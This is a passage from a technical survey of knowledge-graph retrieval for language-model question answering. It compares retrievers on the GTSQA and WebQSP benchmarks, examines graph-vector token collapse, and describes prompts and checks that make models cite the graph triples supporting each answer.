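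Hubs make early choices even harder. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what language Jewish people spoke. In Freebase, the node for Jewish people has 5,308 edges, of which 5,149 lead to individual people and only 25 to languages. Choosing a relation before an entity avoids most of the irrelevant edges, but a method that keeps the "people" relation carries thousands of irrelevant nodes into the next hop.

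### A benchmark with known evidence

Most question sets provide answers but not the triples needed to derive them, so they can't measure evidence recall or precision. Cattaneo and colleagues built GTSQA to supply both. They start from a sample of the graph rather than from a question:

1. A program samples a small connected piece of a graph derived from Wikidata, typically 20 to 100 edges.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a question that a given number of those edges can answer. It also lists the edges, the answer and the seed entities, and writes the question as a formal database query.
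3. A program runs the query. It discards the question if the results don't include the proposed answer, or if any listed edge or seed plays no part in the match. Only 10–25% of candidates survive.
4. Another model rewords the question more naturally.

The database query makes the labels trustworthy, since a model's own list of the edges it used could easily be wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues also checked the facts against a July 2025 copy of Wikidata and removed questions that relied on outdated facts.

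The 1,622 test questions had to pass two more filters. First, each question had to need all of its seed entities. A question about the instrument played by both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish fails, because the graph lists only the guitar for Lickerish, which makes the part about Geffen's child redundant. Second, GPT-4o-mini had to answer each question correctly twice in two tries when given exactly the required triples, and only 8 of 1,630 candidates failed. Human annotators then reviewed 150 of the questions, and for 92% of them both annotators judged that the wording at least mostly matched the query.

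A test question has three required triples on average. About 70% name more than one seed entity, and 31% need three hops or more.

The table shows how GPT-5-mini performed when it answered from each method's evidence. Hits is the share of questions for which the model gave at least one correct answer.

| Method | Hits | Evidence recall | Evidence precision | Triples returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
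| No graph | 31.44% | – | – | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | 41.74% | 36.07% | 37.14% | 3.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.02% | 32.78% | 7.00% | 8.0 |
| GCR, at most two hops | 56.58% | 40.71% | 27.21% | 6.5 |
| RoG | 67.47% | 54.69% | 24.04% | 72.2 |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.24% | 79.09% | 1.29% | 199.6 |

Methods with higher evidence recall generally get more hits, and precision seems to matter much less. Plan-on-Graph has the most precise evidence but the lowest score of any graph method, and it often stopped searching too soon. On the warbler question, for example, it correctly retrieved the edge from the bird to Nauru but then answered without looking up the anthem.

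The number of triples RoG returns varies a lot between questions. If it returned its average of 72 triples every time and three were required, its precision would be at most about 4%. Its mean precision of 24% therefore implies many short lists and some very long ones, so a reader can't count on getting either.

Think-on-Graph's retrieved triples included a correct answer for only 36% of questions, yet the model answered 53% correctly. For at least one question in six, the model gave a correct answer that wasn't in the triples, presumably from memory. This is partly by design, because the original code falls back on the model's memory when the walk reaches its maximum depth without finding enough evidence. With GCR, correct answers were missing from the evidence for at least 9% of questions. A system that answers from memory should tell the reader when no retrieved evidence supports its answer.

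The comparison isn't entirely even. RoG, GCR and SubgraphRAG were trained on about 30,000 GTSQA questions, while the agents had no training. Each method returned its usual number of triples, and the two-hop cap put GCR at a disadvantage on nearly a third of the questions. All the methods also had help that a working system would lack. The benchmark supplied the correct seed entities, and the trained methods searched a reduced graph for each question. Cattaneo and colleagues had restored any required triples lost in the reduction. Recall would probably be lower on a full graph with imperfect entity matching.

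Older benchmarks rank the methods differently. On WebQSP, where no test question needs more than two hops, GCR leads with 92.2% and Plan-on-Graph is third of the five with 87.3%. On GTSQA, with GPT-4o-mini answering, GCR gets 49.9% and Plan-on-Graph is last with 32.9%. Some of Plan-on-Graph's drop may be due to the answering model. Cattaneo and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini for the WebQSP scores too, but Hong and colleagues attribute Plan-on-Graph's 87.3% to GPT-4. Even so, a high score on short questions is clearly poor evidence of performance on long ones.

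### Questions that name several entities

All the methods did badly on questions that combine conditions on three or more seed entities, even when the answer was one hop from each. This is because most of them search from each seed more or less independently, but the answer is a node where the searches meet.

One test question asks which genre the painter Johan Georg Schwartze shares with the painting by Alexander Ivanov in the Russian Museum. Answering it requires identifying the one painting that matches both the artist and the museum, then looking up its genre. Think-on-Graph and GCR explored only from Schwartze. Think-on-Graph returned nothing, and GCR returned his two genres, landscape art and portrait. Plan-on-Graph looked at edges around all three seeds but did not identify the painting. SubgraphRAG found the painting but not its genre, and the model answered incorrectly. Only RoG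 retrieved all four required triples, in a list of 69.

SubgraphRAG's miss fits a wider pattern. It works well on relations it never saw in training but poorly on new arrangements of relations, and its training questions never required another hop after two searches met. RoG handles most new arrangements better than SubgraphRAG but fails when a relation is new.

In a case like Ivanov's painting, the evidence can contain the correct answer without establishing it. GCR's list included "landscape art", but so would a list for any question about Schwartze's genres, and nothing in GCR's list ruled out "portrait".

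A database query handles such conditions easily because it can require one node to satisfy all of them. Yu and colleagues' system is similar. It breaks the question into simple statements with shared placeholders, translates these into the graph's relation names, and looks for a part of the graph that matches the whole pattern. The evidence then has the same structure as the question, which should also make it easier to check, provided the translation is right.

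### Why shortest paths are bad teachers

Path predictors and triple scorers learn from examples of good evidence. Before data sets like GTSQA existed, developers usually had only the seed entities and the answer, so they trained on all the shortest paths between them. In Gregory's case, the shortest path is his own status edge, so the retriever learns to select a fact about the grandfather for a question about a grandchild.

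Longer questions have a further problem. As the distance grows, so does the number of equally short paths, and most of them have nothing to do with the question. Cattaneo and colleagues measured the overlap:

| Hops needed | Triples on shortest paths | Share of these that are required | Share of required triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 19.6 | 52.7% | 89.8% |
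| 3 | 46.3 | 29.6% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 100.4 | 13.3% | 27.5% |

For a four-hop question, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths are required for the answer, and those paths miss nearly three-quarters of the required triples.

A shortcut can still give the right answer. One question asks for the country of the administrative region that includes the Dutch village of Nieuw-Weerdinge. The intended path goes through the municipality of Emmen, but an edge straight from the village to the Netherlands answers the question just as well. If most shortcuts were like this, the low overlap wouldn't matter. Cattaneo and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini the shortest-path triples in place of the required ones. On questions the model had answered correctly from the required triples, its accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops rose.

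They then trained the retrievers on each kind of example. Training on required triples raised SubgraphRAG's Hits from 75.1% to 78.2% and RoG's from 64.2% to 67.5%. Those gains are modest, but RoG's evidence precision rose from 10% to 24%, so someone reading the evidence would find far less irrelevant material in it. A builder who downloads a trained retriever should therefore find out which kind of example it was trained on.

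### Two hundred triples for three facts

SubgraphRAG produces the best answers of these retrievers, but its evidence is the hardest to inspect. For a question that needs three triples, it returns about 200, of which on average only two or three are required. At ten seconds per triple, reading them all would take more than half an hour.

Better models make this problem worse. SubgraphRAG led RoG by 4 points with GPT-4o-mini answering and by almost 11 with GPT-5-mini, apparently because the newer model is better at ignoring irrelevant triples. GPT-5-mini's accuracy kept rising as the list grew to 500 triples, so a developer who tunes the list length for accuracy alone will tend to pick longer lists as models improve.

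One compromise is to give the model the long list and show the reader only the triples it cites. This works for confirming an answer, but it hides evidence the model missed, such as a second correct answer or a triple that contradicts the answer given. It also weakens the existence check, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for a triple to cite is more likely to find a suitable one among 200 than among seven. Readers should still be able to see the full list, ideally with the cited triples marked.

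### Training a selector to shorten the list

Another option is to collect more evidence than needed and train a model to cut it down. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called TalenT. It builds a Steiner tree as G-Retriever does, with $k = 10$ for both nodes and edges, which gives about 32 nodes per question on WebQSP. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model reads this subgraph and lists the nodes to keep. A second fine-tuned model answers from those nodes and the edges attached to them.

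To train the selector, Jin and colleagues write out a target list for each question, with the correct answers first and every other node in the candidate subgraph after them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question with its candidate subgraph and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target list. The weight $\omega_t$ is 1 for tokens that belong to a correct answer and $\lambda$ for tokens that belong to any other candidate node. On WebQSP $\lambda$ is 0.001, so an answer counts a thousand times as much as anything else.

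This trains the selector to find answers rather than evidence. In the *Kafr Kasem* example, "Lebanese" would have a weight of 1. The director, who links the film to the nationality, would have a weight of 0.001, the same as an irrelevant node in the tree, so the loss does not favour the director over irrelevant nodes.

TalenT does answer more questions correctly than G-Retriever, including a version of G-Retriever whose language model was also fine-tuned:

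| | G-Retriever | G-Retriever, fine-tuned | TalenT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP (Hit@1) | 70.49% | 73.79% | 76.97% |
| CWQ (Hit@1) | 45.62% | 49.19% | 55.71% |
| ExplaGraphs (accuracy) | 85.16% | 87.05% | 91.79% |

The selector also cuts the evidence on WebQSP from 32 nodes to 13. The second model scored lower with an untrained selector (68.37%) than with the whole tree and no selector (72.50%).

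The 13 nodes don't have to be connected. Jin and colleagues dropped that requirement so that the list wouldn't fill up with nodes that only join others. Some of the 13 may not come from the candidate subgraph, because the selector is a language model and can add names from memory. TalenT keeps these names as nodes without edges.

Jin and colleagues print one full example, a question about where Kennedy gave his inaugural address. The candidate subgraph contains the speech and the inauguration but no location. The selector adds five nodes of its own, among them "washington d.c." and "united states capitol building". Kennedy did speak at the Capitol, but no edge in the prompt connects the speech to any place. The selector also leaves out the node for the inauguration. Four of the six remaining edges still point to that node by its number, 428, so a reader couldn't tell what they refer to.

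Such an answer has no edges to check, so it can't pass a support check, and it has no provenance either. An existence check may even mislead. The Capitol is probably a node in Freebase, so a lookup in the full graph would succeed even though the system never retrieved that node. TalenT gives added nodes identifiers that begin with "na", which an interface could use to flag them. However, the second model's prompt describes the subgraph as "strong hints" and allows answers from outside it, whereas a grounding instruction would restrict answers to the subgraph.

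It is hard to tell how much of TalenT's advantage comes from memory. The nodes it selected from the tree included a correct answer for 75.3% of WebQSP questions, and the added nodes raised this to 80.3%. This five-point gain is about as large as the improvement in Hit@1 from the selector. Jin and colleagues don't report a run without the added nodes, which would answer the question.

The reported hallucination rate of 4.97% counts an added node only if the node isn't a correct answer and the system's final answer is also wrong. When the final answer is right, as it is in about three-quarters of cases, unsupported nodes aren't counted. The share of selected nodes that come from memory is therefore at least 4.97% and could be considerably higher.

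*SeedER* also trains a selector over a candidate subgraph, but its selector can't output nodes that aren't in the graph. To build the subgraph, it starts from the seeds and scores each neighbour by the average similarity of the question to the node it was reached from, the connecting relation and the neighbour itself. It keeps the highest-scoring neighbours at each hop, up to 500 nodes in all, and a small neural network then picks and ranks 20 possible answers. On a biomedical graph with 129,000 nodes, the 20 included 65% of the correct answers on average, compared with 32% for G-Retriever and 26% for SubgraphRAG with the same text encoder. SubgraphRAG led on GTSQA but did worst of the three here, which is another reason not to assume that a ranking on one graph will hold on another.

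SeedER is also fast, taking about 67 milliseconds per question on part of one GPU. But although the network uses intermediate nodes to score candidate answers, it outputs only the answers, without the paths that led to them. Before a reader could check them, another program would have to recover a path for each answer from the candidate subgraph.

### Matching the method to the graph, the question and the reader

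GCR is a good first choice when a person has to read all the evidence and questions rarely need more than two hops. It returns about seven triples, which form paths that all exist in the graph. RoG is better for longer chains, as long as the graph's relations stay stable and the builder can train it on required triples. Its longest evidence lists will need trimming.

SubgraphRAG suits graphs that keep gaining new relation types, and systems in which a program does most of the checking. It needs an answering model that can handle long lists, but it may not need training on the builder's own questions. When Cattaneo and colleagues trained it on GTSQA and tested it on Mintaka, a set of human-written questions about Wikidata, it scored 85.8%, almost the same as after training on Mintaka. In the same test, RoG scored 79.7%, barely above the 79.1% that GPT-5-mini scored without a graph.

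An agent makes sense when no training questions exist and the volume is low enough that ten or twenty model calls per question are practical. It works best when it starts from a single seed entity. The builder should turn off the fallback to memory or label the answers that come from it. The alternative to an agent is to generate training questions. Cattaneo and colleagues ran their question generator on Hetionet, a biomedical graph, and about as many candidates passed validation as on Wikidata.

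None of these retrievers is reliable enough to use unchecked for questions that combine several conditions. If users keep asking the same few kinds of question, such as which drugs treat one disease and don't interact with another drug, a hand-written database query will do better than any of them, and its result includes exactly the edges that satisfied each condition. TalenT fits cases where getting a correct answer matters more than being able to trace it. To use it where people check the evidence, a builder would have to remove the nodes it adds, or look them up in the full graph and keep only those connected to the rest of the subgraph by real edges.

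Rankings change so much between data sets that published scores can only narrow the choice of method. Users can test two or three candidates on a few dozen of their own questions, after marking the required triples by hand. This is enough to estimate each method's evidence recall and see how long its lists are in practice.

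## Giving the subgraph to the model and asking for cited evidence

A language model takes a sequence of vectors as input, normally one per token of text, so a system has to convert the subgraph before the model can use it. The system can write the nodes and edges out as text, or it can train a second network to compress them into a vector that goes into the prompt alongside the token vectors. G-Retriever does both. A reader can inspect only the text version, which in later experiments also supplied nearly all of the graph information the model used.

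### Writing the subgraph as text

He and colleagues write a table of nodes followed by a table of edges. The Gregory example would look like this:

```
node_id,node_attr
0,gregory the illuminator
1,vrtanes
2,husik
3,saint
src,edge_attr,dst
0,child,1
1,child,2
2,canonization status,3
0,canonization status,3
```

Each name appears only once, which saves tokens when many edges share a node. Jin and colleagues still used this layout in 2026. But a reader can't interpret the line "2,canonization status,3" without the node table, so a program has to translate any edge the model cites.

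Length limits are also a risk because edges are listed after nodes. G-Retriever allows 512 tokens for the graph, and truncating the text from the end removes edges first. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* that 14.5% of WebQSP subgraphs exceeded 512 tokens, though they counted with a different model's tokenizer. If a subgraph is truncated this way, the model may receive every node but not the edge it needs.

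The simplest alternative is to write one triple per line, with all names written out. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) compares this with YAML and JSON, which group facts under their subject, and with Turtle and JSON-LD, two standard notations for linked data.

### Compressing the subgraph into a vector

A graph neural network starts with a vector for each node's text and repeatedly updates it by mixing in the vectors of the node's neighbours. G-Retriever averages the results into a single vector, and a small network called a projector gives that vector the same length as the model's word vectors:

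$$\hat{h}_g = \text{MLP}\big(\text{POOL}(\text{GNN}(S^*))\big)$$

The result, $\hat{h}_g$, goes at the front of the prompt like one extra word. Training adjusts the graph network and the projector to make correct answers more likely, but leaves Llama 2 unchanged. This is useful because the vector takes up one place in the prompt however large the subgraph is, and the facts don't have to be put in a sequence.

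Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* that the vector matches no word in the model's vocabulary. This makes an answer harder to check, because a reader can't read the vector and a model can't quote from it. In another study, He and colleagues asked models to list the nodes or edges that supported their answers, then checked 100 responses by hand. When the model had only the vector, 31% of the nodes and 12% of the edges it cited were in the graph. With G-Retriever, which adds the text, the figures were 77% and 76%. In one example, the model with only the vector was asked what animal was in the bushes. It answered "deer" and listed three edges as evidence, but the animal in the graph was an elephant.

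Models trained on graph vectors may also fail to follow changed instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested six such models on sorting nodes, such as research papers, into categories. When they asked one of the models, LLaGA, for the *least* likely category, it repeated its original answer for about 97% of the nodes it had first classified correctly. Some of the other models did much better. Still, a model that has learned to do one task regardless of the prompt is a poor choice for a new request such as "list the facts you used".

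### What the 2024 ablation measured

An ablation removes one component of a system at a time to see how much each contributes. He and colleagues reported these results on WebQSP:

| Version of G-Retriever | Hit@1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 70.49 |
| Without the projector | 69.70 |
| Without retrieval | 63.84 |
| Without the text | 56.96 |
| Without the graph encoder | 54.62 |

They concluded that the text and the vector complement each other. But removing the graph encoder changed how the model's extra input was trained as well as whether it contained a graph. The version without the encoder used ten trainable vectors instead, the same ten for every question, and these did not go through a projector. This difference in training may partly explain why the encoder looks even more valuable than the text on these numbers.

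Di Francesco and colleagues tested the projector's effect separately from the graph's. They kept the projector but fed it a learned constant unrelated to any graph. This version scored 71.25, slightly above the 70.33 they got when they reproduced G-Retriever. Ten freely learned vectors without a projector scored 52.21. The large drop in the 2024 ablation therefore came from replacing the projector or from having far fewer trainable parameters (about 41,000 instead of 10 million), with little contribution from losing the graph.

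The graph vectors had become almost identical, which Di Francesco and colleagues call token collapse. Over the 1,628 WebQSP test questions, the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors was 0.996. It was 0.593 before the projector, so the encoder produced different vectors for different subgraphs and the projector made them nearly identical. The text already contained the same facts, so keeping the vectors distinct would have done little to reduce the training loss.

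They also altered the trained system's input without retraining it. Computing the vector from another question's subgraph lowered Hit@1 by 0.55 points, which is within the noise, since rerunning the unchanged system moved the score by 1.04 points. Setting the vector to zero lowered Hit@1 by almost 60 points, and deleting the text lowered it by 29. The model therefore needed some vector, but it hardly mattered which graph the vector came from.

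The same collapse appeared in all six configurations of later systems that they tested, including some that use many vectors per subgraph. A two-stage training method kept the vectors distinct and, with a small Qwen model, raised the WebQSP score from 57.13 to 65.79. With Llama 2, it made no real difference on WebQSP and lowered accuracy on SceneGraphs from 81.35% to 72.50%. A graph vector may sometimes help, but a builder who needs citations can reasonably start with text alone.

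A model can still misinterpret facts supplied as text. Di Francesco and colleagues gave a chat version of Llama 2 the complete graph for each ExplaGraphs question, which asks whether one argument supports or counters another. Adding the graph corrected 68 wrong answers but made 50 correct answers wrong. One of those 50 was about legalising the organ trade, and its graph had an edge labelled "is not a" from aiding the poor to exploiting them.

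### Asking for an answer and its evidence

With the subgraph as text, the prompt can number each triple and ask the model for the numbers it used:

```
Answer the question using only the numbered facts.
Reply in exactly this form:
Answer: a short phrase, or NOT ESTABLISHED
Facts used: the number of every fact needed for the answer
Missing: if not established, the link that the facts lack

T1. Gregory the Illuminator | child | Vrtanes
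T2. Vrtanes | child | Husik
T3. Husik | canonization status | saint
T4. Gregory the Illuminator | canonization status | saint

Question: What is the canonization status of
Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?
```

A good reply answers "saint" and cites T1, T2 and T3 but not T4. The program stores each numbered edge's identifier in the graph, so it can find the exact edges cited and show the reader the full triples.

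Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, instead had models copy out each triple they used. This makes checking harder. Canedo's scoring program had to recognise six ways of writing a triple and allow for inexact copies. At first it also rejected correct citations in the Cypher format, because models had copied the short codes that stood for nodes in the prompt. Fixing this raised the share of Cypher citations that matched the supplied facts from 0.686 to 0.839.

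Numbering the edges avoids the matching problem, though Canedo did not test this. However, a model can cite T3 when it should cite T2, and the program will still find a real edge when it looks up T3.

Some research prompts don't ask for evidence. For example, the prompt in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) tells the model to return only the answer entities, without explanation. This is convenient for scoring but gives readers no evidence to check.

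### Which choices change the answer

Canedo ran 16 experiments on the prompt, with 30,841 trials in all. The experiments used 125 questions about Wikidata and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the six is a current top model.

Each question in the study came with a gold query, a database query known to give the correct answer. Instead of using a retriever, Canedo built the subgraph from the triples that this query uses and normally added true facts about nearby entities to reach 50 triples. The main score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Canedo also measured the share of cited triples that were in the supplied subgraph.

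One experiment kept the required triples and gradually replaced the others with triples from an unrelated question:

| Other triples replaced | Answer F1 | Cited triples found in the subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| 100% | 0.583 | 0.888 |

Replacing all of them changed F1 by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also had no clear effect on the 48 questions that the models couldn't answer without a graph, so the models weren't making up for the replacements by answering from memory. Canedo ran this experiment on only four of the six models.

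Evidence precision stayed the same throughout the experiment, although Canedo describes it as a test of retrieval precision. Required triples filled an average of 23 of the 50 places, and only the source of the other 27 changed.

An experiment on subgraph size is a better test of evidence precision. On 77 questions, F1 was 0.752 with the required triples alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and the differences were within the noise. On the full set of questions, going from 50 to 200 triples raised F1 by 0.007. So irrelevant triples did little harm as long as the required ones were present. But even at 200, about one triple in nine was required, compared with about one in eighty in SubgraphRAG's lists on GTSQA, so it is unclear whether the result extends to such lists.

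Citations got slightly worse as the prompt included more unrelated triples, with the score falling from 0.914 to 0.888. Canedo attributes the fall to models citing irrelevant triples more often, but the measure counts any supplied triple as a match, relevant or not. A fall should mean that more of the cited triples weren't in the prompt. Perhaps models kept citing familiar facts about the topic from memory after the experiment had removed them. The answer score didn't reflect the decline, so a system that shows evidence to readers has to score citations separately.

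Losing the required triples had a much larger effect. Canedo gave the models the whole subgraph of another question, under two prompts. Under the strict prompt, the model must answer only from the supplied facts and list the triples it used. Under the permissive prompt, it can combine the facts with its own knowledge.

| Supplied subgraph | F1, strict prompt | F1, permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
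| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |

The 0.231 remaining under the permissive prompt comes from the models' memory. The figure is 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they couldn't. A model has never seen a company's private graph, so it would have almost no relevant memory to use there. The result agrees with GTSQA, where methods with higher evidence recall generally gave better answers. However, Canedo compared only complete evidence with none and did not test a subgraph with one required triple missing.

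The order of the triples had no measurable effect. Placing the required triples first, instead of scattering them at random, changed F1 by less than 0.01, whether the prompt held 50 or 200 triples.

The choice of format mattered only for one-hop questions, where the best and worst of seven formats differed by 0.234, compared with 0.036 for three-hop questions. The two weak formats, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, identified relations by Wikidata codes such as P166 instead of names such as "award received". Canedo suspects that the missing names caused the gap, but the experiment didn't vary names and syntax separately. Turtle had the highest F1 even though its printed sample also shows only codes for relations, which complicates this explanation. The sample may be incomplete, because Canedo counts Turtle among the formats with names.

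Writing out relation names makes sense anyway, because readers need them too. Turtle also had the lowest share of citations that matched the supplied facts, at 0.796, compared with 0.902 for plain sentences and 0.907 for a table. Plain sentences used only 644 tokens for an average subgraph, while the most verbose format used 2,383. Plain sentences or a table are therefore the better choice for a system that shows its evidence.

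Canedo also tried three changes to how the model works through the facts:

- Asking for the evidence before the answer raised the share of matching citations by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021.
- Telling the model to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions of two to four hops.
- Supplying the facts one hop at a time gave an F1 of 0.520, compared with 0.578 for the whole subgraph at once, even though each step contained exactly the right triples.

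These effects are small. The last is still a good reason to put the whole subgraph in a single prompt.

### The grounding instruction

Telling a model to "answer using only the provided facts" greatly lowers its score when no facts are provided. In Canedo's tests without facts, models scored 0.035 with this instruction, 0.019 with a reworded version, and 0.299 when told to answer to the best of their knowledge. The models could evidently answer many of the questions without the facts, but they mostly followed the instruction not to.

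This produced a false finding in Canedo's own early results. The first comparison used the strict prompt when the model had a graph but dropped the restriction when it had none. That seems natural, since an instruction to use the supplied facts looks pointless when there aren't any. The table shows F1 for the longer questions:

| Condition | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, strict prompt | 0.31 | 0.21 |
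| No graph, free to use memory | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| No graph, strict prompt | 0.04 | 0.06 |

When the strict prompt is used both with and without the graph, the graph improves F1 by 0.27 at three hops and 0.15 at four, although the four-hop gain rests on 12 questions and could be chance. The first two rows appear to show the graph making answers worse, by 0.08 at three hops and 0.34 at four, but only one of those two conditions allowed the model to use its memory. Canedo at first took this drop as evidence that graphs written as text interfere with longer reasoning, but later retracted the finding.

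Despite the retraction, a graph may still hurt in some cases. Under the permissive prompt, the score on four-hop questions was 0.425 with a graph and 0.545 without one. But the prompts in that comparison still differed, and only four of the 12 subgraphs contained the complete answer. A fair test of what a graph adds would use the same instructions with and without it.

The one- and two-hop questions also all came from the LC-QuAD 2.0 dataset, and the longer ones all came from QALD-10. The subgraph contained the full answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but only 16 of the 43 QALD questions, which also have more than twice as many correct answers on average. Any apparent effect of the number of hops, including the finding that syntax matters only at one hop, could instead come from differences between the datasets.

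Canedo could not measure how much the instruction harms answers when the subgraph is correct, which is what builders would most like to know. The strict prompt requires a line that begins with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allows any form of reply. The scoring program reads the required line easily but needs a backup method for free text. The instruction appears to lower F1 by 0.045 with the backup on and to raise it by 0.039 with the backup off. Both results are statistically significant and come from the same replies. The scores of 0.579 and 0.627 for correct subgraphs therefore don't show that the permissive prompt is better. A fair test would request the same reply format in both prompts and change only the grounding sentence.

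### When the model should decline

If a reader has to be able to check the answer, the prompt should tell the model to use only the supplied facts, because an answer from memory can't be traced to an edge in the subgraph. If being right matters more, the prompt can let the model use its memory too, but should require it to put anything it didn't get from the facts on a separate, labelled line.

A prompt with the instruction also needs to let the model decline to answer. Canedo's strict prompt gave no such option and required a short answer and a list of evidence, whatever the facts contained. The pattern above lets the model answer NOT ESTABLISHED, a fixed phrase that a program can recognise and count.

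The easiest case is an empty subgraph. The program can report that it found no evidence without calling the model at all.

A subgraph about the wrong entity is harder to catch. One of Canedo's questions was where the poet Alexander Pope is buried. The program that matched names to nodes picked the wrong Alexander, so the subgraph held facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model with the strict prompt should decline to answer. With the permissive prompt, it may well give the correct place from memory, but nothing in the subgraph would support that answer.

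The model should also decline to answer when a link in the chain is missing. Without T2 in the Gregory example, the facts still include a son of Gregory and a saint called Husik, and a model could easily guess that the two are related. The "Missing" line should then name the missing link, such as Vrtanes's children, so the system can search for it. If the missing fact is whether Husik is a saint, the model should still reply NOT ESTABLISHED rather than "not a saint", because the graph may be incomplete.

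Some questions have several correct answers, and the facts may support only some of them. The prompt can ask the model to give those answers and note that the list may be incomplete, since declining to answer would waste good evidence.

F1 doesn't measure whether a model declines at the right times, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score about zero. Canedo writes that the models did not detect a wrong subgraph, but also attributes the near-zero score under the strict prompt to the model declining to answer, and the score is consistent with either explanation. A builder should therefore count refusals separately on complete subgraphs, on the same subgraphs with one required triple removed, and on subgraphs taken from other questions. Refusals should be rare on the complete subgraphs and nearly universal on the other two.

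## Checking the cited nodes and edges against the graph

Once the model has answered and listed the facts it used, checking takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. List the triples cited for each claim.
3. Run the existence check, using each triple's identifier.
4. Run the support check on all the triples cited for the claim.

A program can reliably list the cited triples and look them up in the graph. Splitting the answer into claims and judging whether the triples support each one depend on what the sentences mean, so these steps usually need a language model or a person, and either can make mistakes.

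### Splitting an answer into claims

A one-word answer needs to be combined with the question to form a complete claim. For the Gregory question, "saint" becomes "Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild has the canonization status saint". Naming the grandchild also helps, because if a program splits the claim into "Gregory has a grandchild" and "the grandchild is a saint", the evidence for each half could be about a different grandchild.

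*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system that splits longer biomedical answers into separate claims. GPT-4.1 rewrites the answer as triples, and a second program looks for known kinds of entities and relations in the same text. The system merges the two sets, and a model screens them for consistency with the answer. For example, a sentence about vitamin B12 becomes two claims, one of which can be right while the other is wrong: that a deficiency raises homocysteine levels, and that homocysteine is a risk factor for heart disease.

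Some of the paper's examples show how splitting can change a claim. In one, the sentence describes DMRT1 as a sex-determining gene, but the triple only associates it with sex determination, which is easier to support. In another, a leukemia-associated factor represses the protein RhoA in response to SRC activation. The triples omit "leukemia associated", which leaves the name of a whole family of proteins, and add that SRC activation induces the factor, which isn't quite what the sentence means. A checker could approve these triples even if the original sentence were wrong, so the judge should see the sentence too.

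### Looking up the edges

An existence check should use identifiers because many nodes share a name. It also has to check direction, since the graph contains (Gregory, child, Vrtanes) but not (Vrtanes, child, Gregory). If a graph stores a relation both ways under different names, such as "child" and "father", the program needs a list of these pairs, or it will reject correct citations.

A line in the prompt may also stand for more than one edge. In one of the formats in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model gets a list of conditions linked to the proteins a drug acts on, but not the proteins' names. No single edge corresponds to an entry in that list. A system that summarises paths like this has to store the edges behind each line so that the check can look them up.

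Chen and colleagues avoid invented edges by having a program assemble the citation list from edges the model has selected in the graph, so the model never writes an edge itself. The program also rejects edges with weak support scores and edges that repeat a fact already selected, since three versions of one fact can look like three pieces of evidence. A model judges whether the evidence fits the medical hypothesis only after these checks, which saves model calls.

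During training, Chen and colleagues give their system the full reward for sound citations if the cited edges exist, are distinct, score high enough and have a recorded source. An edge can pass these program checks and still have nothing to do with the patient, so they use a separate judge to assess relevance.

### Does the evidence establish the claim?

The table applies both checks to six possible citations for the answer "saint". As in the earlier prompt, T1 gives Vrtanes as Gregory's child, T2 gives Husik as Vrtanes's child, T3 gives Husik's status as saint, and T4 gives Gregory's status as saint.

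| Citation | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| T4 | Pass | Fail: the edge is about Gregory himself |
| T3 | Pass | Fail: nothing connects Husik to Gregory |
| T1 and T3 | Pass | Fail: nothing makes Husik a child of Vrtanes |
| (Gregory, grandchild, Husik) and T3 | Fail: the graph has no "grandchild" edge | Not run |
| T1, T2 and T3 | Pass | Pass |
| All four | Pass | Pass, though T4 is unnecessary |

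The answer is right in every row, so an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these citations. T4 is the most misleading because a reader who looks it up will find the exact edge the model cited, including the word "saint". The invented "grandchild" edge, by contrast, is true but isn't in the graph.

If someone has translated the question into a formal database query, a program can do the support check as well. It runs the query on the cited edges alone. In simplified form, the query for this question is:

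```
find ?status where
  Gregory   child                 ?a
  ?a        child                 ?b
  ?b        canonization status   ?status
```

Given only T4, the program finds no child of Gregory and returns nothing. Given T1, T2 and T3, it returns "saint". Cattaneo and colleagues supply a query like this with every GTSQA question. In a live system, a model would have to write the query, and if the query didn't match the question's meaning, the wrong evidence could pass the check.

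Without a query, a judge has to compare the edges with the claim. Direction matters because "A inhibits B" doesn't support "B inhibits A". Dates matter because an edge that records someone's office doesn't show that they still hold it. Wikidata can attach start and end dates to such a fact, but a bare triple leaves them out. It also leaves out other qualifiers, such as the dose at which a chemical affects a disease.

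Each edge in the chain also has to start from the entity where the previous one ended. If T2 leads to one Husik and T3 starts from another, the chain is broken, and a program can detect this by comparing identifiers. Checking whether the system matched the name in the question to the right node is harder, because it may require knowing what the user meant.

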